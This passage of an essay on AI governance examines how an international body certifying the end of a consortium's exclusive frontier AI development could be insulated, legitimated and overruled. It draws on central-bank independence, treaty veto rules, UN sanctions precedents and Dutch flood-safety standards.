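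The certifying body might, however, refuse a certificate many times. Only a certificate settles the question, so anyone who wants exclusivity to end can keep asking after each refusal. Irish voters rejected the EU's Nice Treaty in 2001 and its Lisbon Treaty in 2008. Each time the government negotiated some reassurances and held a second referendum, which passed, and nobody then proposed a third.

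Suppose that the body's test wrongly passes an unsafe world 5 per cent of the time. The chance that it does so at least once in ten independent tries is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If each review has a 5 per cent chance of certifying wrongly, and the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one wrong certification is 23 per cent over five reviews, 40 per cent over ten and 64 per cent over twenty. A state could therefore get the certification it wanted by forcing repeated reviews, without bribing or threatening anyone. In practice the reviews would not be fully independent. If a model fooled every test in the same way, ten reviews would carry little more risk than one. But changes of method, staff and membership between reviews would make them more independent and bring the risk over ten reviews closer to 40 per cent.

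The body could compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the total risk near 5 per cent over ten reviews, it would have to cut each test's error rate to about 0.5 per cent. But a stricter test fails a safe world more often. If the original test passed a safe world 80 per cent of the time, the stricter one would pass it about 46 per cent of the time on the same amount of evidence, assuming test scores follow a bell curve. A safe world would then pass after an average of about 2.2 reviews instead of 1.25. With annual reviews, that means about eleven extra months of exclusivity, which seems a small loss when H is a hundred times B.

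A treaty could also set a minimum gap between reviews or require new evidence before the question is reopened. Either rule would help the consortium keep its monopoly, so the founders should set the length of the gap in advance and let the certifying body, rather than the consortium or its leading members, decide what counts as new evidence.

Ending exclusivity would also be hard to undo, and the danger could grow quickly afterward. Larsen and colleagues describe this problem for limits on perplexity. While a limit holds, researchers keep discovering better training methods that nobody is allowed to use. If the limit is relaxed, companies can apply them all at once and return to something close to the original trend. Similarly, companies that looked years behind the consortium when the body issued the certificate might catch up much sooner. The body would have to judge what outsiders could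 build a year or two after exclusivity ended, but its best evidence would concern what they could build when it made its decision.

### Rules that are hard to change

Political scientists call anyone whose agreement is needed to change a law a veto player. Moser's *Checks and balances, and the supply of central bank independence* (1999) applies the idea to McCallum's complaint that governments can take back whatever they delegate. A central bank is safer if two chambers with different preferences must both agree to change its statute, because one of them will usually prefer the existing statute. Keefer and Stasavage likewise expect independence to be a more effective commitment where several players hold a veto.

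Of the argument's premises, an international certifying body best satisfies the one about veto players. It could have many, since states often require unanimity to amend a treaty. The same rule would also make the founders' mistakes hard to fix. As a rough illustration, if each state independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting a sensible correction and a 50 per cent chance of supporting a harmful change, each additional state whose consent was required would make both less likely to pass.

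| Who must agree | Sensible correction passes | Harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 states | 81% | 25% |
| All of 5 states | 59% | 3% |
| All of 10 states | 35% | 0.1% |
| Any 8 of 10 states | 93% | 5% |

The first few vetoes provide most of the protection against harmful changes. Under unanimity, going from five states to ten blocks few additional harmful changes but many more useful ones. Requiring eight votes out of ten does well at both blocking harmful changes and allowing useful ones. Real states vote in blocs, so ten members might amount to two or three independent veto players. The United States and China would each have a veto under any rule, because the ban would mean little if either left.

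The founders would certainly make some mistakes about measurement. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, and a year later the best model had nearly exhausted its tasks. If a treaty had used those tasks in its test, the member states would already have needed to amend it. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, a two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds everyone. Other amendments bind only the states that ratify them. A certifying body's treaty could similarly require unanimity to change the members' tenure or the body's funding, and put the technical test in an annex that a large majority could change. But a coalition that couldn't dismiss the body's members could then try to loosen the test instead.

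### If the body decides nothing

In 1990 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. In 1991 it made lifting the ban on Iraqi exports conditional on disarmament, which UN inspectors would verify. The sanctions had no end date, and lifting them required a new Council decision, which either the United States or Britain could veto. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq had repeatedly obstructed and deceived the inspectors, so there was good reason to doubt it. But American investigators concluded in 2004 that it had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the invasion of Iraq.

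The UN sanctions on Iraq continued by default, so the states that wanted to keep them only had to prevent a decision. When sanctions lapse by default, the states that want them to end have that advantage. In 2000 the Security Council limited its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to twelve months, and the embargo ended on schedule because the Council did not vote to extend it. Whether exclusivity continues or ends by default would similarly determine who gained from blocking appointments to the certifying body, withholding its funding or hiding evidence.

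| Rule | Whom it favours | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity continues until the body ends it | The consortium, its leading members and people who fear early release | A monopoly that outlasts its reason |
| Exclusivity lapses on a set date unless the body renews it | Excluded states and companies waiting to enter | Release while the risk is still high |
| The body ends exclusivity in stages | The first companies admitted, and anyone who wants delay | Early entrants who lobby against later ones |
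| A certificate expires unless the body renews it | The consortium, which gets its monopoly back | Entrants who won't invest, or who refuse to stop |

If the body falls silent, the threshold model favours continuing exclusive development. Nobody would have a trustworthy estimate of p, and with harm a hundred times the benefit, a suspicion that p exceeds 1 per cent is enough to justify waiting. However, this default gives the consortium's leading members a reason to paralyse the body.

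The founders could reduce the temptation to leave the body without a quorum by making the lack of one hurt the consortium as well. For instance, if the body lacked a quorum for a year, the ban on everyone else could stay in place while the consortium had to stop training more capable models. Neither the consortium nor its would-be competitors would then benefit from an empty body. People who wanted all frontier development to stop would benefit, and so might a leading member that was content with the models it already had. The states that own the consortium would also have to enforce the rule against it, which might be the weakest part of the plan.

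### Opening in stages

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, stay below it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, and then set the next limit. A certifying body could also proceed in stages. It might first let outsiders train models no more capable than those the consortium had run safely for several years, and raise that limit if the results were good.

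Opening in stages can be justified before full release is safe enough. If p is 2 per cent, twice the threshold in the example, full release is not yet justified. But a first stage with a few licensed developers might bring a benefit of only 0.3 while limiting the harm to 10, because inspectors can still shut the developers down. The threshold for that stage would be 0.3/10, or 3 per cent, so the body could go ahead with it.

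A staged process also restores some of the repetition that makes central banks accountable. The body could publish a forecast of what would go wrong at each stage, and outsiders could check it against events before the next decision. Four stages with a 5 per cent error rate at each would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one mistake, but early mistakes should do much less damage than a mistaken full release. However, a good record at low capability may be weak evidence about higher capability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as perplexity falls, does not know what they will be, and admits that developers may not be testing for them today.

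Reversible certificates would need their own default rule, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a clever one. The Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions, but any participating state could complain of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted them back could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and declared the sanctions restored a month later. Russia and China could not veto the restoration, but they refused to recognise it.

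Once companies had spent billions on AI data centres, governments would be reluctant to close them, and companies that foresaw this would build as fast as possible. Kydland and Prescott describe the same problem with houses built on a flood plain. If companies instead believed that the body would revoke certificates, many would not invest, and opening up AI development would bring few of its benefits. A fund to compensate companies for idle equipment would ease both problems by making closures easier for governments to accept and investment less risky for companies.

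### Why insulation could still help

The best argument for insulating a certifying body is simpler than the economists' inflation argument for independent central banks. In their model, the public's own preferences produce the inflation bias, so insulating a central banker who shares those preferences does not reduce it. Similarly, Lohmann (1998) argues that independence stops politicians from inflating the economy before elections only if central bankers are imperfect agents of those politicians, perhaps because they dislike inflation more.

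At least in the threshold model, a certifying body's bias comes from its members' private gains. If members have nothing to gain or lose from the result, the threshold returns to 1 per cent whether the outside pressure was to end exclusivity or to keep it. Long single terms, a guaranteed budget, limits on later employment and protection from dismissal all reduce what a member can gain or lose. These measures help whichever way the pressure pushes, but founders must know its direction to choose an appointee who leans the other way.

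The lack of a good measure makes this protection more valuable in one respect. If a central bank gives in to a president, inflation will probably reveal it within a few years, and the public can react. If a certifying body gave in, people might find out only after a disaster. A needless delay might never come to light, because nobody can see the medicines that companies would have developed without it. The public could do little to punish a bad decision, so the founders would have to rely more on removing the motives for one.

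Insulating members from governments would not remove motives that come with the job, such as fear of blame for a disaster. If members gave the gains from ending exclusivity only a tenth of their proper weight, their threshold would be 0.1/100, or 0.1 per cent, the same as for the state protecting its monopoly. Insulation could make this bias worse, since no government could press them to take the harms of delay seriously.

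Appointing some members from countries and professions that would bear those costs might help. The treaty could also require each member to publish signed estimates of p and of the cost of another year of exclusivity at each review. An overcautious member could still overstate p or understate the cost, but would have to defend both estimates at the next review.

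## Legitimacy and the power to overrule

The rules that protect a certifying body's members from governments also protect them from the public those governments represent. If nine people whom nobody could vote out decided whether the rest of the world could resume a dangerous and profitable activity, many people would question their right to do so.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A certifying body would need both. States and companies would ignore its certificates if they didn't believe it had the right to issue them, and they might be justified in ignoring them if it had no such right.

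### The objection and its premises

The case against the body can be set out in five steps.

1. The body's decision binds billions of people.
2. The decision moves power and wealth from some of them to others.
3. Those people can't vote out the members who make it.
4. A decision of this kind is legitimate only if the people it binds can vote out those who make it.
5. The body therefore has no right to decide.

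The claim about billions of people is true, though the effect is mostly indirect. A ban on frontier training directly restricts only the few states and companies that could do it, but ending the ban too early or too late could harm everyone. Some of those people would live in countries that joined reluctantly, because the MAGIC proposal would restrict chip exports to any country that stayed out. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state's consent to the WTO counts for much when staying out would do it so much harm, and the same doubt applies here.

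The decision would almost certainly also move power and wealth, but so would a fixed expiry date or a vote of the member states, and the ban itself would already have done so. This makes the choice very important, but it doesn't follow that an independent body is the wrong one to make it.

Voters could not remove the members of a certifying body, but they cannot remove judges or central bankers either. Moravcsik, in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*, argues that the functions the EU insulates from voters are mostly ones that states commonly insulate at home. This precedent supports a certifying body only weakly, because many states let officials license medicines and nuclear plants, but none has let officials decide when a monopoly on a technology this powerful should end. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, points to another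 difference. A national parliament can usually overrule an agency by passing an ordinary law, whereas overruling a certifying body, like overruling the European Central Bank, would probably take a treaty amendment.

The argument depends on the claim that such a decision is legitimate only if voters can dismiss the people who make it. That claim is too strong, because it implies that no constitutional court is legitimate. The standard also could not be met worldwide because, as Buchanan and Keohane observe, there is no global political structure or public that could support a global democracy. The realistic alternative to an independent body is a vote of governments, some of them unelected.

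Scharpf argues that the more deeply a policy infringes on interests people care about, the more justification it needs. Few decisions would infringe on those interests more than the decision about when exclusive international AI development may end, so the certifying body's defenders need to show what could justify its authority in place of elections.

### Efficiency, results and consent

Majone (1998), who defends independent agencies, argues in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that politicians can transfer powers to an agency but "cannot transfer their own legitimacy". The agency has to earn its own by achieving results in a narrow field and following procedures that outsiders can check. Majone thinks it can do this when its task is to improve efficiency, through policies that can benefit some people without making others worse off. Because redistribution does make some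 people worse off, he argues that elected politicians should decide who loses.

Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like an efficient policy, since almost everyone gains, while ending a monopoly looks more like redistribution. Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006), agree with Majone that governments may insulate purely efficient policies from political control, but they doubt that many policies are purely efficient. Their continuum starts near the efficient end with court rulings on property and food safety decisions, followed by interest rates and competition policy, then most market regulation, and finally public spending. Deciding whether the risk is below 1 per cent resembles a food safety decision. Deciding whether 1 per cent is low enough is closer to a spending decision, because it determines who bears the danger and who gets the benefits.

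Follesdal and Hix have two further objections that would apply even if the body decided well. A benevolent ruler may give people what they want, but people have no assurance that the next ruler will. People also form their views by hearing rivals argue, so officials can't just look up what the public wants and supply it. They think that where no official opposition exists, people who dislike a policy end up opposing the whole system, as anti-EU parties do. A state that found the certifying body's standard too strict might likewise attack the ban itself, unless the treaty gave the state a way to argue about the standard.

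Scharpf distinguishes between legitimacy earned through participation, by responding to what people want, and legitimacy earned through results, by solving their problems. Democracies rely on both, and Scharpf says that doing well on one can't fully make up for failing on the other. A certifying body would depend almost entirely on results, which the public could barely observe. Scharpf proposes a less demanding test for international agreements. Reasonable voters can't expect the terms they would have chosen alone, only terms that leave them better off than having no agreement. Exclusive development might pass this test if the alternative were a reckless race, though a country that doubted the danger would dispute that this was the alternative.

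Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard between the consent of states, which they think asks too little, and global democracy, which asks too much. It has three parts:

- Democratic states must continue to consent, perhaps by periodically reaffirming the treaty.
- The institution must not persist in serious injustice, must bring benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and must live up to its own declared goals and procedures.
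- Outsiders must get enough reliable information to judge all this, and to challenge the institution's goals and the question of whom it answers to.

Periodic reaffirmation would weaken the body's insulation from political pressure, because each renewal would give a hostile state a chance to end the body or bargain over its members. A long interval, such as ten years, would reduce this risk.

China is a harder problem. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an illegitimate government can't confer legitimacy by consenting, and that requiring every state's consent would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". On this view, China's agreement might be necessary for a ban without adding anything to the body's right to rule. The Chinese government would be unlikely to sign a treaty justified in those terms. The founders would need a rationale that both sides could accept, and Scharpf's comparison with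 no agreement at all is more likely to qualify.

Buchanan and Keohane also allow that an institution might fail one or two of their substantive tests and still be legitimate if the alternative to having it were bad enough. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone could use this exception to excuse almost any defect. But the body has to estimate how bad the alternative would be, so it can't cite its own estimate as the reason to overlook its faults.

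### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a task should meet before legislators insulate it from day-to-day politics. The table applies these conditions to two versions of a certifying body. One chooses the acceptable level of risk itself, and the other only determines whether the risk is below a level that politicians have chosen.

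| Tucker's condition | Body that chooses the acceptable risk | Body that only finds whether it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians can specify the goal | No | Partly |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Politicians would struggle to keep a promise | Yes | Yes |
| The tools work, and experts exist outside the agency | Weak, since most experts would work for the consortium | Weak |
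| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | No | Mostly |
| Legislators can oversee it | Difficult across many states | Difficult, but easier with a clear goal |
| The job brings enough prestige to motivate its holders | Probably | Probably |

Tucker's condition about distribution, values and power matters most here. It concerns an agency's choices rather than their consequences, so a certifying body could meet it even though a certificate would shift power whatever its members intended. Similarly, a judge who enforces a debt may bankrupt a company without deciding how wealth should be distributed. If the member states had already settled what level of risk would end exclusivity, the body would trigger the transfer of power without choosing it.

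Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* notes that Tucker thinks delegation has gone too far in some areas, while the agencies that keep the financial system resilient may have too little protection from politics. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that legal checks on agencies are necessary but can't cure a democratic deficit. However, he wrote his principles for healthy constitutional democracies, and under a US–Chinese treaty only one legislature could oversee the body in the way he has in mind.

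### Separating the standard from the finding

The Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, divides decisions about flood safety in this way. Politicians set in law the flood risk that each stretch of dike may carry, and engineers inspect the dikes and report which ones fall short. For decades, dikes on the most populous part of the coast had to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years.

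An AI treaty could do the same. In the threshold model, the states would agree that exclusivity ends when p, the chance that ending it is unsafe, falls below a figure such as 1 per cent. The states would decide how to weigh medicines against catastrophe by setting that figure, and the body would estimate p.

The division is less clean than it looks. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. The certifying body would also lack anything like the long records of water levels that Dutch engineers have. Suppose that its five members estimated p at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 6 per cent. The median is 0.8 per cent, which meets a 1 per cent standard, but the average is 1.8 per cent, which doesn't. If the body could pick its method after seeing the estimates, it could pick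 the result it wanted. So the states would have to choose the method for combining estimates in advance, along with the standard.

The states might refuse to set an acceptable level of risk. A government that publicly accepted a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would invite attacks from voters who would accept only zero. Legislators often avoid such numbers. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". For a pollutant that does some harm at any level, the agency has to decide how much harm is tolerable. A treaty that ended exclusivity when AI was "adequately safe" would likewise leave the certifying body to decide how much risk to accept. If the states can't agree on a figure, they could at least require the body to publish its risk estimate and then vote on whether that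 risk is acceptable, though by then each state would know what it stood to gain.

Opening in stages also raises the question of who goes first. A body that licensed the first few developers would be allocating great wealth. The states could instead set the entry rules themselves and have the body check only whether each applicant's safeguards met them.

### A mandate in dispute

People can still argue about the limits of a narrow written task. The European Central Bank's main task is price stability, while economic policy belongs mostly to national governments. In March 2015, with inflation too low, the bank began buying government bonds on a large scale, and its holdings passed €2 trillion. Buying bonds also lowers governments' borrowing costs, and a group of German citizens complained to their constitutional court that the bank was making economic policy. The EU's Court of Justice upheld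 the programme in December 2018.

On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court rejected that ruling by seven votes to one. The judges called it incomprehensible and held that the bank had acted beyond its powers, though they did not find that it had illegally financed governments. They objected that the bank had never shown how it weighed the benefits for inflation against the effects on savers, house prices, public debt and failing companies that survived on cheap credit. Unless the bank supplied that explanation within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

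The European Central Bank insisted that it answered only to the EU's court. But it allowed the Bundesbank to give internal documents to the German government and parliament, and in July 2020 parliament voted that the documents were sufficient. The purchases continued. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

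The German judges' complaint would put a certifying body in a difficult position. Ending exclusivity would affect jobs, national security and the balance of power. If the body ignored these effects, it could be accused of not considering them, but if it weighed them, it would be making the choices that Tucker reserves for politicians. The treaty could require it to describe the side effects without counting them in its finding, and leave the states to act on them.

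Naming a single court to hear challenges would be worthwhile, but a judge in Washington who thought the body had exceeded its powers might still refuse to recognise a certificate. The EU already had such a court when the German dispute arose, and that dispute was settled when elected politicians accepted an explanation.

### Three powers to overrule a central bank

Majone thinks a democracy must keep some power to overrule an agency, because the agency's decisions can have effects well beyond its field. A merger ruling may affect a whole country's industry, and only elected politicians should settle the resulting conflict of values. But Majone wants overruling to be "neither too easy nor too difficult", because an agency isn't independent if politicians can overrule it without difficulty, and it loses legitimacy if overruling it is nearly impossible.

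Majone's example of a good balance is the German Cartel Office, which can block mergers. The economics minister can allow a merger that the office has refused, but must first get the opinion of another independent body, the Monopoly Commission, and everyone can see what the minister is doing. Ministers have rarely overruled the office, though one approved Daimler-Benz's purchase of the aerospace company MBB against its decision.

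Several countries have given governments a similar power over central banks. Canada's came out of a crisis in 1961, when John Diefenbaker's government blamed high unemployment partly on the tight monetary policy of James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada. Coyne refused to resign, so the government introduced a bill declaring his office vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the Senate rejected it after hearing Coyne's defence. Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the bank only by an open, written instruction. Parliament put that into law in 1967.

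| Law | What the government can do | Conditions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1967 | Order the bank to follow a specific policy | Consult the governor, then publish the directive and put it before Parliament | A period stated in the directive |
| New Zealand, 1989 | Replace price stability with another economic goal | Publish a formal order and put it before Parliament | 12 months, renewable |
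| United Kingdom, 1998 | Give the bank directions on monetary policy | "Extreme economic circumstances", and a vote of both Houses within 28 days | Three months |

New Zealand's law let ministers change the bank's aim but not falsely claim that the existing aim had been met. The British law is the strictest about timing and the only one of the three that requires the government to cite an emergency.

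No government has used any of these powers. The threat of publicity may have deterred ministers from overruling a bank without good reason, but they may also have had easier ways to get what they wanted. New Zealand's finance ministers, for example, agreed the inflation target with the governor. After the 1996 election they widened its range from 0–2 per cent to 0–3 per cent, and in 2002 they raised the bottom of the range to 1 per cent. These were public changes to the target, so they didn't undermine the bank's independence in pursuing it.

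### Why a costly override can beat none

Rogoff's conservative central banker keeps inflation low but does too little in a severe recession. To address this, Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, proposed that the government appoint such a banker but keep the power to overrule or dismiss them at a cost to itself.

In the earlier inflation example, the banker who gives output a weight of 0.25 leads the public to expect inflation of 0.5 per cent. If a shock then threatens to cut output by 10 points, the banker would set inflation at 2.5 per cent, and society's loss would be about 53. The government would prefer 6.25 per cent, which would reduce the loss to about 39, so it would gain about 14 by overruling the banker.

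Suppose that overruling costs the government 9 in the same units. It would then do so, and the banker knows it. The banker therefore raises inflation to 3.25 per cent, just enough to make overruling not worth the cost, and society's loss falls to 48. Nobody has to use the power for it to work. In an ordinary year with no shock, the government would gain less than 1 by overruling, so it leaves the banker alone and inflation stays at 0.5 per cent. (The numbers ignore a small rise in expected inflation, because the public knows that the banker will sometimes give way.)

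Attaching a cost to overruling works because the government's gain from overruling grows quickly with the size of the shock. A well-chosen cost deters the government from overruling in ordinary times but still allows it in emergencies.

Certification is different, because the gain from overruling the body depends on whether it has refused or issued a certificate. Suppose, as before, that ending exclusivity brings a benefit of 1 and does harm of 100 if it proves unsafe. If the body refuses a certificate when ending exclusivity would be perfectly safe, the world gains only 1 when the states overrule it. If the body issues a certificate when p, the probability that ending exclusivity is unsafe, is 20 per cent, blocking it saves the world an expected 19.

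The same cost doesn't suit both overruling a refusal and blocking a certificate. Suppose that some states would gain 4 privately from ending exclusivity. If overruling a refusal cost them 0.5, they would do it at any p below 4.5 per cent, far above the 1 per cent at which the world breaks even. A cost of 4 would lower their threshold to 1 per cent, but would also stop states with no private interest from ever correcting an overcautious body. A cost of 4 works much better for blocking a certificate. Disinterested states would act if p were above 5 per cent, and states with a private gain of 0.9 from the monopoly would act if it were above 4.1 per cent. Neither would act on small disagreements.

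Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter* that a government suffers for interfering only if an audience notices and punishes it. Voters can punish a government severely, but they can't follow technical excuses as well as bankers and economists, who have less power. Germany's Bundesbank had both audiences, along with regional governments that defended their right to appoint some of its council. Lohmann thinks international bodies perform badly partly because they lack such audiences. A certifying body would have some, including excluded states, companies waiting to enter and safety researchers, but they would want different things. Chinese leaders also face no competitive elections. The treaty should therefore build consequences for interference into its procedure instead of relying on publicity.

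### An override for a certifying body

The treaty could give the states two different powers.

A majority of member states could extend exclusivity by suspending the body's certificate. They would have to vote publicly within sixty days and publish their reasons. The suspension would last twelve months, and the states could renew it once, by a two-thirds majority. The consortium could not train more capable models during the suspension, so the states that owned it would also be held back by the delay. Suspension would require a majority of states as well as of voting shares, because under Forethought's plan the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could otherwise suspend a certificate alone.

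To end exclusivity after the body has refused, the states would need more agreement, perhaps three-quarters of the members, and a six-month wait. They could overrule the body only by changing the standard, as New Zealand's ministers could change the bank's aim, and not by declaring AI safe. If the body put p at 2.5 per cent and the limit was 1 per cent, they could raise the limit to 3 per cent and defend that figure in public. If they thought the body's estimate was absurd, they could ask a new panel for a second estimate, but only once, since repeated reviews would make a wrong certificate more likely.

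The argument for making exclusivity easier to keep than to end is that a mistaken release could be permanent, whereas a needless suspension loses a year or two of benefits.

The objection to this asymmetry is that it would add to several others. Exclusivity may continue by default, members may fear blame for a disaster more than for delay, and the states best placed to organise a suspension are those that profit from the monopoly. Each bias towards caution may be defensible alone, but together they could make exclusivity permanent. Permanent exclusivity would harm, among others, patients in countries with no vote. The poorer state in the earlier example, which doubted the extinction risk, would also think the asymmetry much too large.

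The objection is a good reason to limit the suspension strictly to two years, after which the certificate would take effect unless the body withdrew it on new evidence. The limit would be dangerous if the body had made a terrible mistake and wouldn't admit it, but without one the states could reduce the body to an adviser by suspending its certificates indefinitely.

The United States or China could still leave the treaty, but an override would give a dissatisfied state another option to try first. Lohmann borrows the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. An override would work similarly, since suspending a certificate would do less damage than the collapse of the treaty.

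### Accountability without control

Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into standards that officials must meet, information that lets others judge them, and sanctions for failing. Insulation is meant to remove the usual sanctions, dismissal and refusal to reappoint, so accountability has to rely more on standards and information. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) adds a third kind of legitimacy, "throughput", to Scharpf's two. It depends on how openly and accountably officials work between receiving the public's demands and producing results.

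Majone considers a duty to give reasons the simplest and most effective way to make an agency accountable. Courts, experts and critics can test the reasons officials give, and officials who must explain themselves are likely to decide more carefully. The Bank of England's governor has to write an open letter to the chancellor whenever inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point. A certifying body could be required to write a similar letter when one of its forecasts proved wrong, for example if a first stage of opening produced more serious accidents than it had predicted.

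Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong. A certifying body would have to keep some dangerous evidence secret, so it would need reviewers whom both sides trusted, such as an outside multinational team with access to that evidence. Every few years the team could check the body's methods and publish its conclusions, but it would have no power to reverse decisions. The Bank of England commissioned a review of this kind from Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who in 2024 recommended large changes to its forecasting.

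Dissents also give people who disagree with a decision an official version of their argument, which partly answers Follesdal and Hix's complaint about missing opposition. But a signed dissent shows a government how its own national voted. The EU's Court of Justice, whose judges serve renewable terms, publishes neither dissents nor vote counts. The legal scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that an international court can have at most two of three things: independent judges, openness about how each one voted, and accountability through reappointment. A certifying body whose members served single terms could publish every vote because it would give up reappointment. Some governments might still punish members after they returned home, so the treaty could offer members at risk the right to settle in another member state.

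Legislative hearings would let elected politicians question the body without instructing it. The European Central Bank's president appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year. Tucker wants legislators to ask separately whether an agency is doing its job and whether the job still makes sense. Legislators might conclude that the certifying body's estimates were careful but that 1 per cent had become the wrong limit, which is a matter for the states. Chief Justice Roberts worried that protected officials come to depend on Congress. The same could happen here if the legislators holding the hearings also controlled the body's money, which is another reason to fix its budget for years at a time.

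The US Congress would ask harder questions than China's National People's Congress, which rarely challenges the government in public, and countries outside the treaty would have no hearing. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A certifying body could avoid some of this imbalance by publishing a draft of each finding and accepting comments from any government, company or research group in the world. Its members would have to answer the main criticisms in writing before they voted.
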